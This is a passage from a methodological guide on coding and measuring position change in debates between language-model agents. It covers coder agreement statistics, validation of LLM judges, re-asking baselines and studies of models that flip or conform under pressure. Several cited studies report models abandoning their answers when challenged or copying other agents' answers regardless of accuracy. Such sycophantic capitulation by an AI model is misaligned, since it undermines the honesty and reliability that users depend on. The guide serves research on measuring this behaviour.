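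An instruction may also have little effect. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues tried different reviewing prompts, the direction and statistical significance of the style effects stayed the same. Researchers who adopt any of these remedies should therefore repeat the style swap on a new sample of records. They can also run the test on several judges, since switching to a model that is less sensitive to style may work better than rewording the prompt.

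## Human annotation and agreement between coders

Most checks on a model judge depend on people, who code a sample, confirm that a rewritten text kept its original position, or read the texts that the judge coded differently across runs. People make coding errors too, so researchers need to know how good the human codes are before using them as a reference.

### How often people err

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, looked for labeling errors in four datasets from 2019 to 2022 that record whether one text is factually consistent with another. They had several language models label 160 examples from each dataset. Two of the researchers then took the examples where the models disagreed with the original label and coded them independently, in shuffled order and without seeing either label. They concluded that 6.2% to 21.2% of the original labels were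 wrong, depending on the dataset.

Those rates could be too low, because nobody rechecked the examples on which the models and the original label agreed. They also depend on the two researchers being right, and before discussion the two agreed on only 75.7% of the examples. Crowd workers with minimal qualifications did much worse, with a kappa of 0.07, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

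Human errors are often omissions. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) compared routine annotations at the language-learning company Duolingo with later, more careful ones. The labels record what a sentence reveals about its speaker, for example that the speaker is a parent or a vegetarian. For eight of nine labels, over 90% of the routine annotations were correct (precision above 0.9). But recall was often around 0.5, so the routine annotators missed about half of the sentences that should have had the label.

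The gap is probably smaller in ordinary annotation work. Gao and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which a model had disagreed with the annotators, and they refined the guidelines between the two rounds, so some of the "missed" labels reflect a changed definition. Still, coders could make the same kind of error in a debate. A coder will rarely invent a condition, but may well overlook "if traders are compensated" in the middle of a long, courteous message. If a sample had 30 hedged turns, a coder with a recall of 0.5 for that code would find 15 and code the other 15 as something else.

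### Recruiting and training

A debate study needs at least two coders, preferably people who don't know its hypotheses. Researchers often code their own data because they know the rules best, but hoping for a particular result can bias their coding.

It is best to recruit all the coders at the same time. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), a study of paraphrases in news interviews, recruited annotators in separate rounds, and the later recruits passed fewer quality checks and took longer. The researchers couldn't explain the difference and now recruit everyone at once. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to measuring agreement, warns that paying coders a flat rate per item rewards speed over accuracy, and recommends fair hourly rates based on how long the work takes.

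Coders then practise on a pilot set. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, trained three students, all native speakers of Setswana, on 65 tweets in two rounds and had them discuss their disagreements between the rounds. A pilot for debates should include both channels and every code in the codebook. Since some codes are rare, researchers may have to pick examples of them by hand. The pilot turns shouldn't count towards the final agreement figures, because the coders have already discussed them.

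### Coding alone, blind and out of order

Both coders should code every turn in the sample without seeing each other's codes or the judge's. Gao and colleagues show annotators the model's output only after they have made their own judgement, because seeing a suggestion first can anchor that judgement.

Like a model judge, human coders shouldn't know the channel, the experimental condition or the agent's role. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, describe a 2018 experiment that shows why. Ten people coded 200 statements on immigration from Austrian party manifestos as positive, negative, or neutral/unclear. The experimenters randomly labelled each statement with one of four party names or none. The Green Party's name raised the probability of a "positive" code by 22 percentage points and lowered that of a "neutral" code by 19. The far-right Freedom Party's name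 made coders more negative, while the two centrist parties' names had no detectable effect.

Human coders can remember earlier texts, unlike a judge that receives each text in a separate call. Researchers should therefore shuffle the texts and keep an agent's public turn far from its private record of the same point in the debate.

Coding turns in order is faster and gives coders more context, but a coder who reads a debate from start to finish may expect the agents to converge and see a change too early. If the turns are shuffled instead, showing each one with the latest public message, as in the judge's prompt, preserves most of the context coders need.

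Shuffling also protects comparisons if a coder's standards drift. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical pattern in research papers, annotators could label sentences as "annoying". Within one group of sentences, one annotator applied this label to 5.6% in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. Because the sentences were in random order, the drift affected every group about equally. If a debate study coded all its public turns in the first batch and all its private records in the second, such a shift would look like a difference between the channels.

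The same study repeated 80 items without telling the annotators. One annotator gave 61 of them the same label both times and the other did so for 67, so they contradicted themselves on 24% and 16%. People are probably more consistent when labeling positions than when labeling what annoys them. But hidden repeats take little extra work, and if a coder often disagrees with their own earlier codes, perfect agreement with another coder isn't a realistic target.

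### Opinions and fatigue

Coders' own opinions can still affect their judgement when the speaker is hidden. *EVINCE* (2024) cites a 2016 study in which Republican annotators often thought that news about Republican scandals was negatively biased, while Democrats considered the same coverage neutral. *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* (2024) cites experiments in which annotators' ideology and political knowledge interfered with their judgement of political stances.

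All coders have opinions, so researchers can ask them to answer the debated question before they start coding. It helps to have coders from both sides. If those who support closing the high street code the same turns as "for" more often than those who oppose it, their opinions may be the reason. This comparison needs several coders per side, since two individuals can differ for many other reasons.

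Annotator fatigue is easier to monitor. Abdulmumin and colleagues had their three annotators label seven batches of 500 tweets, and measured agreement with a version of kappa that assumes all categories are equally likely by chance. Kappa was 0.76 across the whole project, which is "excellent" by the usual convention, but it fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. Two of the annotators also gave longer and longer runs of the same label, which suggests that they were paying less attention. Working speed was a poor warning sign, because the annotators sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was still stable.

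The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the annotators labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three did so within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day passed between the first and the last. This doesn't mean coders should work simultaneously, because the later batches were also the most spread out, so fatigue could explain part of the difference. The annotators may also have been sitting together and talking, since all three labelled the same tweet within a minute 901 times. The researchers describe the work as independent, but the timestamps can't confirm this. A debate study should calculate agreement for each batch during coding, and give the coders a break or more training if it drops.

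### Settling disagreements

After both coders submit their codes, someone has to choose a final code wherever they differ, a step called adjudication. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, the more experienced of the two annotators decided. This is simple, but it gives one coder's reading priority in every disputed case. A third person who doesn't know which coder gave which code is a better adjudicator.

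Alternatively, the coders can discuss their differences. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, agreement between the two researchers rose from 75.7% to 93.2% after discussion, and kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.85. One researcher may have given way to the other, so the higher figures don't show how reliably people code alone. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about AI harms, reports agreement from before the annotators resolved their differences, which is the better practice. Researchers should therefore keep the original codes and publish them with the final ones.

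The adjudicator should also record why the coders disagreed. If one of them overlooked a few words, the correction is straightforward. If the codebook has no rule for the case, the researchers need to add one and recode every affected turn in both channels, including those the coders had agreed on.

Coders sometimes disagree because the text is ambiguous. Abdulmumin and colleagues counted 1,448 disagreements between annotators over "negative" and "neutral", compared with 420 for the next most common pair of labels. They attribute this partly to indirect and ironic phrasing in Setswana political commentary, which can leave it unclear whether a writer is stating a fact or criticising someone. A debating agent might similarly write, "Fine, do what you like with the street." One coder could read this as consent and another as a refusal to take a side. Under the high-street codebook, the final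 code is then "unreadable", but the original codes still show how each coder read the sentence.

When coders disagree about a text, researchers can show it to a few new readers to check whether the text is ambiguous or a coder was careless. If the new readers also disagree, the wording is probably the cause.

### Four measures of agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items to which both coders give the same code:

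Po = matching items / all items

Percent agreement is easy to understand, but two coders who label almost every turn "unchanged" will agree on most turns even if they code carelessly. The other three measures subtract an estimate of the agreement expected by chance.

Cohen's kappa is

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), with Pe = Σ p₁(k) × p₂(k)

where p₁(k) and p₂(k) are the shares of items that the first and second coder put in category k. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for anything worse. It fits two coders who have both coded every item into unordered categories.

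Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Do / De

Here Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. For two coders, complete data and unordered categories, Do = 1 − Po and

De = 1 − Σ n(k) × (n(k) − 1) / (n × (n − 1))

where n(k) is the number of times the two coders together used category k, and n is the total number of codes. Alpha also works with more than two coders and with missing codes, so it suits a study in which five people each coded part of the sample. It can also treat some disagreements as worse than others, for example "for" against "against" as worse than "for" against "hedged". (The code "no position" has no natural place on such a scale, so this requires leaving it out or making a further decision.) James says that alpha equals kappa for two coders with complete data. In fact, the two are close when the coders use the categories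 about equally often, but they can differ noticeably when one coder uses a category much more than the other.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently:

AC1 = (Po − Pg) / (1 − Pg), with Pg = Σ q(k) × (1 − q(k)) / (K − 1)

where q(k) is the average of the two coders' shares for category k and K is the number of categories. When nearly all items belong to one category, kappa's estimate of chance agreement is very high, and AC1's is very low. AC1 is useful alongside kappa in such data.

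Chance agreement cannot be observed directly, so it has to be estimated from a model of how coders would assign codes without the agreement of interest, as *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) emphasises. The paper also cites a warning that AC1 is "not a drop-in replacement" for kappa, because it changes that model. Researchers should therefore decide which measures to report before they see the results. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement together with kappa and alpha, because labels in safety tests are often almost all the same.

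### When changes are rare

Changes of position are often rare, which is where these measures differ most. Suppose, in a constructed example, that two coders each mark 100 turns as changed or unchanged compared with the agent's previous turn:

| | Second coder: unchanged | Second coder: changed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: unchanged | 92 | 3 | 95 |
| First coder: changed | 3 | 2 | 5 |
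| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The coders agree on 94 turns. Each marks 95% as unchanged, so for kappa the chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and

κ = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

Alpha is also about 0.37. For AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, and

AC1 = (0.94 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) ≈ 0.93

The same table therefore gives 94% agreement, a kappa of 0.37 and an AC1 of 0.93, all of them correct. But a study of position change depends on the turns marked as changed, and each coder confirms only 2 of the other's 5. Reporting only the 94% or the AC1 would hide this, while the kappa alone would suggest poor coding in general, although the coders agree almost perfectly about which turns are unchanged.

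Real data show the same pattern. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered "yes" to one question in only 11.8% of cases. Kappa for that question was 0.411, and AC1 was 0.846. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, kappa was exactly 0 for some sets of items because one annotator used a single category throughout. Kappa is always 0 in that situation, however often the annotators agree, because the observed agreement equals the estimated chance agreement.

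### Agreement by category, by channel and with an interval

It helps to report agreement separately for each category. For category k this is

2 × n(k,k) / (n₁(k) + n₂(k))

where n(k,k) is the number of items that both coders put in category k, and n₁(k) and n₂(k) are the numbers that each coder put there. In the rare-change example, the result is 184/190, or 97%, for "unchanged" and 4/10, or 40%, for "changed".

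Studies should also report agreement separately for each channel, because pooling can make kappa look much better. Suppose two coders label 100 public turns. They agree on "for" in 84 and on "against" in 2, and each coder alone chooses "for" in 7 of the other 14. In 100 private records, they agree on "against" in 84 and on "for" in 2, with the same split on the rest. Kappa is about 0.15 in each channel but 0.72 when the channels are pooled.

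| Texts | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Public turns | 86% | 0.15 |
| Private records | 86% | 0.15 |
| Both together | 86% | 0.72 |

The pooled kappa is high because the coders agree that public turns are mostly "for" and private records mostly "against". It is weak evidence that they can identify the exceptions within either channel. This is another reason to hide the channel from coders, since two coders who knew only the channel and guessed its more common code 91% of the time would still have an expected pooled kappa of about 0.67.

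Averaging across experimental conditions can also hide differences in agreement. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers compared GPT-4o with the human coders of the immigration statements, alpha was 0.68 for statements with the centre-left party's name and 0.37 for those with the Freedom Party's.

Reports should give a confidence interval for each figure, especially for rare categories. In the rare-change example, a standard 95% interval for kappa runs from about −0.03 to 0.77. Each coder confirms 2 of the other's 5 changes, and an exact 95% interval for that share runs from 5% to 85%. The sample is too small to show how well these coders recognise changes. With ten times as many turns and the same proportions, each coder would confirm 20 of the other's 50 changes, and the interval would run from 26% to 55%.

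Even these intervals are too narrow if several turns come from the same debate, because an agent may repeat a phrase that the coders find difficult. Researchers can allow for this by repeatedly resampling whole debates with replacement, calculating agreement for each sample, and reporting the range of the middle 95% of results.

There is no universal threshold for acceptable agreement. According to Vallejo Vera and Driggers, Krippendorff considers an alpha above 0.8 satisfactory and one below 0.67 poor. James notes that researchers dispute these thresholds, particularly for subjective tasks. An alpha of 0.8 could still be too low for a study in which researchers expect positions to change in only 5% of turns.

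### Errors that coders share

Agreement between coders shows that they apply the codes consistently (reliability), but not that the codes record the position the text takes (validity). Suppose two coders both forget the rule on conditional support and code all 20 hedged turns in a sample of 100 as "for". If they agree on everything else, kappa is 1 even though a fifth of the codes are wrong.

Human coders and model judges can also share an error. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave the immigration statements to four older models, the Green Party's name made the models more likely to answer "positive", as it had with the human coders. The increase was 14 percentage points in the study's most cautious analysis and 46 in one closer to the analysis used for the human coders. Testing these models against people who had seen the same party names would count some of the shared bias as accuracy.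 Two model judges may also agree because they share a bias, having learned from much the same text.

Some reliability statistics are even less informative about a judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) built 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims that the answer might contain. Zhu assembled the answers from these claims, so the correct verdict on every claim was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers, and 180 of its replies were readable. KR-20, a traditional measure of whether the items on a test give consistent results, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the error-free ones.

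The figure of 0.52 therefore shouldn't be taken as the judge's reliability, since a perfect judge would have received the same figure. Nearly all of the actual judge's mistakes were accepting claims that were absent. It accepted 10.4% of those claims and rejected only 0.1% of the claims that were present. In simulations with the judge's overall error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed from one another.

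Zhu explains that one judge with one prompt provides no variation attributable to the judge. A second coder provides some, so kappa is more informative than KR-20 here. But kappa also depends on the texts being coded. Suppose two coders each misclassify 5% of the changed turns and 5% of the unchanged ones, independently of each other. With these error rates, their expected kappa is about 0.81 if half of the turns are changed and 0.45 if only 5% are.

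Zhu recommends reporting how often a judge errs in each direction against known correct labels. In a debate study, planted positions and carefully adjudicated human codes can serve as those labels. The confusion matrix from the capitulation study is an example of this kind of comparison. Researchers can also use the human codes to correct their final estimates. They should vary the wording of the prompt to test whether it affects verdicts, since repeating one prompt measures only random variation.

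### When a judge can replace a coder

A model judge doesn't need to match a human reference perfectly, because individual people don't either. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test that compares the judge with human annotators. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the judge agrees with the remaining ones about as well as that person did. It requires the same people to have labelled every item.

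Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove this requirement. Their test needs at least three human codes per item, but they can come from different people:

1. Draw a random sample of items, with replacement, and three human codes for each.
2. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for these codes.
3. Replace one of the three codes for each item with the judge's code and calculate alpha again.
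4. Repeat this several hundred times and check whether alpha falls by more than an acceptable margin.

The default margin is 10% of the human disagreement. If alpha among people is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so alpha with the judge included has to stay above 0.56. The judge passes if alpha stays within the margin in about 95% of the repetitions.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt that asked for reasoning first, the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35.3%). Counting each judge's best result from up to five prompting methods raised this to 95 (47.3%), though some of the increase may come from having several attempts. Results varied greatly by task. On a dataset about loneliness, alpha among the human coders was 0.90, but replacing one of them with a judge lowered it to between 0.18 and 0.61,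 and no judge passed. On another dataset, every judge passed. Passing on a different task is therefore weak evidence that a judge can code positions in a debate.

The test is fairly practical, since about 100 items were often enough. Omar and colleagues recommend it only if alpha among human coders is at least 0.2, because a judge that answers at random can pass when people hardly agree. On one image dataset with independent correct labels, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

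A debate study with two coders would need a third for these items. It should also run the test separately for public turns and private records, because a judge that passes on a mixture of both could still be unreliable on one of them. The test usually compares the judge's codes with human codes, so it can miss a bias that the judge shares with the coders. Because two of the three codes in each mixed panel are human, passing shows only that the judge can replace one coder. If it codes the whole transcript alone, there are no human codes to offset its mistakes.

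## Measuring position change over turns

To measure position change, researchers have to compare two turns. They can code every turn separately and then compare the codes, which is called differencing, or they can show a coder both turns and ask whether the position changed. The two methods can give different results for the same debate, and neither shows whether another agent's message caused a change.

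### Separate codes or a direct comparison

Differencing needs only the codes a study already has. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) applies it to agents' own questionnaire answers. After every turn, the agent answers the same questionnaire on a 1-to-5 scale, with the whole conversation so far in its context, and the scores form a trajectory over the debate.

With five turns, five codes are enough for all ten possible comparisons, and those comparisons can't contradict one another. If turns 1 and 2 have the same code, and turns 2 and 3 do too, then turns 1 and 3 also match. The drawback is that random errors in either of the codes being compared create false changes. A position on the border between "hedged" and "for" may also be coded "hedged" in turn 3 and "for" in turn 4, although the agent wrote nearly the same thing twice.

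When a coder compares two statements directly, what counts as a change depends on the question the coder is asked. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, count only reversals. They had two Qwen3 235B agents debate for ten rounds. The defender argued for an assigned claim, such as that entrepreneurship benefits society, and the challenger disagreed in every round. GPT-4o-mini then compared the defender's opening statement with each of its replies. The prompt, which specified a "Major reversal, not just minor concessions", told GPT-4o-mini to return 1 if the defender now advocated the opposite, explicitly rejected its original view or adopted the challenger's, and 0 if it had only made concessions.

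That threshold suits a study of agents that give up their position completely. Agent A in the high-street debate would probably score 0 in turn 3, when it offers conditional support, and 1 in turn 5, when it backs the closure. But the prompt has no clear code for a defender that ends up undecided, neither advocating the opposite view nor defending its original one, so two judges could easily code it differently. A third option for "no longer holds the original position, but has not adopted the opposite" would solve this.

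Kelley and Riedl also ran conversations in which a user wanted a shortcut that conflicted with a long-term goal. The judge scored a reply 1 if it merely played down what the goal required. This threshold is much lower than the one in the debates, so a higher rate of 1s wouldn't mean the models gave in more easily.

The choice of reference turn also affects what the flip rate measures. The judge compared every reply with the opening statement, so the flip rate in round 8 is the share of defenders on the other side in that round, including those that switched in round 3 and stayed there. The odds of a flip grew by about 65% per round. Challengers that drew on invented personal experiences produced significantly more flips than those with generic rebuttals. Giving the defender a short profile of the challenger made no significant difference. All the defenders faced ten rounds of objections,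 so the study can't show how many would have drifted without them.

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), a study of conversations between people and language models, compares consecutive messages instead. GPT-4.1 receives the full conversation and labels each step "agree" if the later message moved towards the motion, "disagree" if it moved away and "same" if it did neither. Because the labels describe only the direction of change, someone who first rejects closure outright and then reluctantly would get "agree" while still being against it.

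Comparing only consecutive turns and counting only large changes can miss gradual change. Suppose an agent moves from "never close it" to "not this year", "perhaps on Sundays", "most days" and finally "close it". A judge looking for major reversals might find none in the four steps, although the first and last messages are on opposite sides.

A judge may also be more likely to report a change if it is told which text came later and how many rounds of pressure came before it. Kelley and Riedl's prompt includes the round number and, where available, the earlier rounds. It would be safer to show the judge the two texts in random order, without round numbers, and ask whether they take the same position.

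Differencing is probably the better main method for most debate studies. It records the direction and timing of each change, and the coder doesn't need to know that the study is about change. Direct comparison is a useful check on the pairs with different codes and on a random sample of the pairs with the same code. If the judge finds no real difference in most of the supposed changes, the coder is probably switching between codes for positions that fall near the boundary between them.

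### Four measures of change

Let x(1), x(2), …, x(T) be an agent's codes in one channel. Four measures describe its path:

- First change: the earliest turn t at which x(t) ≠ x(1).
- Number of changes: how many turns after the first have x(t) ≠ x(t−1).
- Net change: the difference between x(1) and x(T).
- Return: whether the agent takes its original position again after leaving it.

Agent A's public codes in the high-street debate were against, against, hedged, no position and for. The coder must decide how to treat turn 4, in which A only asks a question. *StanceFlip* (2026), a benchmark for predicting changes of stance in conversations, assumes that a stance persists until the speaker explicitly updates it. It calls a move from no known opinion to a clear one "establishment" and doesn't count it as a flip.

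The high-street codebook doesn't let coders carry a position forward, so turn 4 keeps its code of "no position". But researchers can still skip that turn when they calculate changes and compare turn 5 with turn 3. They could also count only moves between "for" and "against". The results are:

| Measure | Every code counts | "No position" skipped | Only changes of side |
|---|---|---|---|
| First change | Turn 3 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 |
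| Number of changes | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Net change | Against to for | Against to for | Against to for |
| Return | No | No | No |

Skipping turns without a position seems the best default, because asking a question isn't a change of mind. Researchers should still report how many turns they skipped, since an agent that stops taking sides may be avoiding a conflict.

Suppose the compensation scheme collapses and A writes in a sixth turn, "Leave it as it is." If turns coded "no position" are skipped, A has three changes, no net change and a return in turn 6. Comparing only the first and last turns would miss all three changes.

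The average turn of first change leaves out agents that never change. If four of ten agents first change position in turn 3 and the other six never do, the average is turn 3, which makes the group look much less stable than it was. Reporting the share of agents that have changed by each turn is better. Here that share is 0% by turn 2 and 40% from turn 3 onwards. Longer debates also give agents more opportunities to change, so researchers should report the number of comparisons along with the number of changes. With turn 4 skipped, A's first five turns give two changes in three comparisons.

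The direction of change also matters, and a single flip rate does not show it. In *Are You Sure?* (2023), researchers challenged models' answers and recorded the changes. When the task was to say whether a summary was consistent with its source, eight of the ten models switched from "consistent" to "inconsistent" more often than the reverse. On two other tasks, the more common direction varied by model.

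An average position can stay the same even when agents move, because movements in opposite directions cancel out. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards the middle of the scale, whether they were assigned to support or oppose the proposal. If a supporter falls from 5 to 4 and an opponent rises from 1 to 2, their average stays at 3. A table of first codes against last codes avoids this problem because it separates agents by starting position.

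### Changes without a new message

An agent may change its answer simply because someone asks again. The re-asking baseline is the rate at which this happens when no other agent has sent a new message. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* measures this rate in detail. Five GPT-4o agents independently answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test. The researchers kept the questions on which the agents disagreed and excluded eight with missing data, which left 1,040 questions, or 5,200 agent–question pairs.

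Each agent answered these questions again in three separate calls. All three started from the same first answer and ended with the same request to reconsider. They differed only in what the agent could see:

| Condition | Shown with the question | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | The agent's own earlier answer | 36.98% |
| Stance-only | Also the other four agents' answers | 46.85% |
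| Full reasoning | Also the other agents' reasoning | 50.56% |

Without the first condition, discussion would appear to have changed half of the answers, although more than a third changed with no input from other agents. The additional changes didn't improve the group's decisions. The majority vote was correct on 77.35% of the 4,900 questions both after self-reflection and after full reasoning.

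The study also uses the matched calls to classify each pair. Under self-reflection, 1,923 pairs changed and 3,277 stayed the same. Of the stable pairs, 960 (29.30%) adopted another agent's answer in the stance-only condition, which the study calls strict conformity. Another 487 did so only after seeing the reasoning, 1,687 never changed, and 143 fit none of these categories.

The 29.30% shouldn't be taken as the effect of the other agents. The 960 pairs are 18.5% of all 5,200, and the raw change rates of the first two conditions differ by just 9.87 percentage points. In 1,094 pairs, the agent changed its answer under stance-only but not under self-reflection, but 581 pairs with the opposite pattern partly offset these in the raw rates.

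If the other agents' answers had no effect, the two calls would be repetitions of the same test, and these two numbers would be about equal. Some of the 960 agents may therefore have kept their answer by luck in the single self-reflection call. According to the study, a single call can miss some conformity when answers vary by chance, but the same variation can also produce false cases of conformity. The 581 pairs aren't all due to chance either, because seeing that others agree may stop an agent from changing its answer.

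A second self-reflection call would help estimate how much of the 29.30% would have occurred anyway. Some agents that were stable in the first call would probably change their answer in the second and happen to match another agent's, and the share of agents that do this is the estimate.

The wording of the request has a large effect on how often answers change. In a test on all 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science benchmark, with three first answers per question, 8.8% of answers changed when the prompt was "Please answer this question again", compared with 16.7% when it was "Please reconsider this question". The difference is 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 4.4 to 11.6. A baseline therefore needs the same wording as the question in the debate.

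The baseline also needs to be measured on the same questions as the debate. In the main experiment, the self-reflection rate on GPQA-Diamond was 39.24%, more than twice the 16.7% found with similar wording. The higher rate covers only the 105 questions on which agents had disagreed, and disagreement is a sign that the answers were already unstable. Subtracting a baseline measured on all questions from changes on disputed ones would exaggerate the debate's influence.

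Models differ even more. These are the results on MMLU-Pro, with the last column for DeepSeek and Qwen calculated from the study's counts:

| Model | Disputed pairs | Changed under self-reflection | Stable pairs that adopted another agent's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 705 | 11.91% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o | 5,200 | 36.98% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-Plus | 1,685 | 74.07% | 38.7% |

Each model had its own set of disputed questions, so part of the difference may come from the questions. Still, one model's baseline can't be used for another. Qwen3-Plus also changed less often when it saw the other agents' answers (47.83%) than when it saw only its own. Subtracting the own-answer rate from this one would give an influence of −26 points. The researchers suggest that the other answers may have steadied a model that is very unstable when asked to reconsider.

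These rates come from an old model, GPT-4o, on questions with correct answers and with only one round of contact between agents, so they should not be applied to a debate about a high street. The method can be applied there, with one adjustment for public turns. If researchers leave out B's message, A has to speak twice in a row, which may itself affect what A writes, so they can replace B's message with neutral filler of the same length.

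For example, suppose researchers make two copies of each of 100 debates, just before B proposes a trial. In one copy, A reads the proposal, and in the other, it reads a remark about the meeting's timetable. If A's position changes in 30 debates after the proposal and in 18 after the remark, the proposal's content accounts for 12 percentage points. Reporting only the 30% would make its influence look more than twice as large.

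Even a low baseline adds up over several turns. If an agent has a 5% chance of changing spontaneously at each turn, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one change in turns 2 to 5 is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19

Nearly a fifth of agents would then show a first change in a five-turn debate without any influence from the others.

### The effect of having stated an answer

Whether agents can see their earlier answer also affects how often they change it. On the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, answers from identical first calls, with no earlier answer in the prompt, differed in 22.4% of comparisons. When agents could see their earlier answer and were given the neutral request to answer again, 8.8% of answers changed.

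*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports a more direct comparison. Models gave a first answer, received advice, and then made a final choice. They changed their answer in 17.2% of cases when they could see the first answer and in 33.2% when it was hidden. One possible explanation the researchers considered is that a model copies its visible answer without working through the question again. If so, a stable position might be weak evidence of how the model responds to the arguments.

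A model's stated answer to one question can affect its answer to another. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) placed a "Yes" or "No" in the model's own previous turn and measured how this shifted its answer to a different question. Nothing in the conversation asked the model to be consistent. The paper traced the effect mainly to one direction in the model's internal activity that is shared across topics. Removing that direction left at most 17% of the effect. Answers to a series of yes-or-no probes in one conversation could therefore depend on one another. If the first probe asks about permanent closure and the second about a trial, the second answer may partly reflect the first.

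Qian measured the probability that two open models gave to each survey option before each of their turns. The probability of the option an agent chose rose sharply after the agent first stated its position. Before Qwen3.8-27B had stated anything, the option it went on to choose had an average probability of 45.9%. At the next measurement, with its stated answer in the context, the probability was 93.0%. For Inkling, it rose from 77.7% to 98.7%.

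Qian attributes the jump to having stated an answer, not to the debate, and leaves each agent's first turn out of the analysis of later movement. Other differences between the measurements may also have contributed. The second measurement included the other agent's opening answer and message, and the agents had reasoned before choosing an option, while the probability measurements had reasoning switched off. Still, a jump this large makes a probe from before the debate a poor starting point for measuring persuasion. An agent that moves from 46% to 93% on its own option appears to have become much more convinced, but most of the difference may come from seeing its own answer.

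A re-asking baseline should show the agent as much of its own earlier text as the debate does. The history usually omits private positions, so they may change more often than public ones even when the agent sees the same arguments before giving each.

### Five measurements of the same debates

Qian's study also shows how much the apparent change in position depends on what researchers measure. It used three kinds of group: three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, three different GPT-5.6 models, and a mix of Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. The models debated in pairs and in threes. Before each turn, the speaker received a friendly instruction to look for common ground, a hostile instruction to test every position for weaknesses, or no instruction about tone.

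The ranges in this table run across the kinds of group:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement that the speaker reports with the message it is answering | "Strongly agree" in 70.7–96.3% of replies with the friendly instruction and 9.5–19.3% with the hostile one |
| Agreement that a model judge finds in the reply | Same label as the speaker's in 81.8–92.2% of replies, kappa 0.71–0.85 |
| Change of position at a turn, in pairs | Survey option switched in 4.1–5.2% of turns |
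| Strength of the position, for the two open models | Probability of the chosen option nearly constant, endorsement of the earlier reasons lower for one model |
| First position compared with the last | Survey option unchanged in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons |

The first two rows measure agreement with the previous message. Agents rarely changed their answer to the survey question, so using these rows to measure positions would greatly overstate the effect of a hostile instruction. The effect of tone also varied between pairs of models. In hostile turns, 71.3% of replies between two copies of Terra were labelled "leaning agree", while 43.7% of replies between models from different developers were labelled "leaning disagree".

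A follow-up experiment distinguished disagreement from position change more clearly. In pairs of models from different developers, one agent received a private instruction to oppose the message it was answering. The other agent labelled 76.0% of its replies "leaning disagree", compared with 25.7% in the original debates. But it switched its survey option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% originally.

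Switches were concentrated in turns where the other agent had just leaned towards disagreeing and the speaker strongly agreed with the objection. In this situation, the speaker switched its option in all 16 and all 19 turns in the two groups made up only of GPT-5.6 models, and in 11 of 20 turns (55%) in the mixed group. These samples are small. Even if the turns were independent, the results would be compatible with a true rate as low as 79% in the group with 16 turns, and anywhere from about 32% to 77% in the mixed group. Several turns can also come from the same question, which makes the rates even less certain.

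The 100% figure is also less surprising because the agent produced its agreement label and its survey option in one output, and the prompt required the option to fit the reply. An agent that strongly agrees with an objection to its own answer has usually changed that answer already. The result therefore shows that the outputs were consistent, but it is weak evidence about what makes an argument persuasive.

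The probability measurements can detect a change in position even when the chosen option stays the same. Qian asked the two open models to rate their agreement with their own earlier position text from 1 to 7, once after the other agent's argument and once after filler of about the same length. When both agents leaned towards disagreement, Qwen's average rating was 6.74 after the filler and 5.81 after the argument. Across all cases of pushback, its most likely rating fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 comparisons. Inkling's ratings hardly changed. Codes such as "for" and "against" would miss this softening, although it may concern an agent's reasons more than its conclusion.

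One author did a small check of the judge's decisions, but only those on agreement with the previous message. Only a second model checked the judge's decisions on whether a position text had reached a new conclusion. The main results on position change depend less on these decisions, because a program can compare the chosen options directly.

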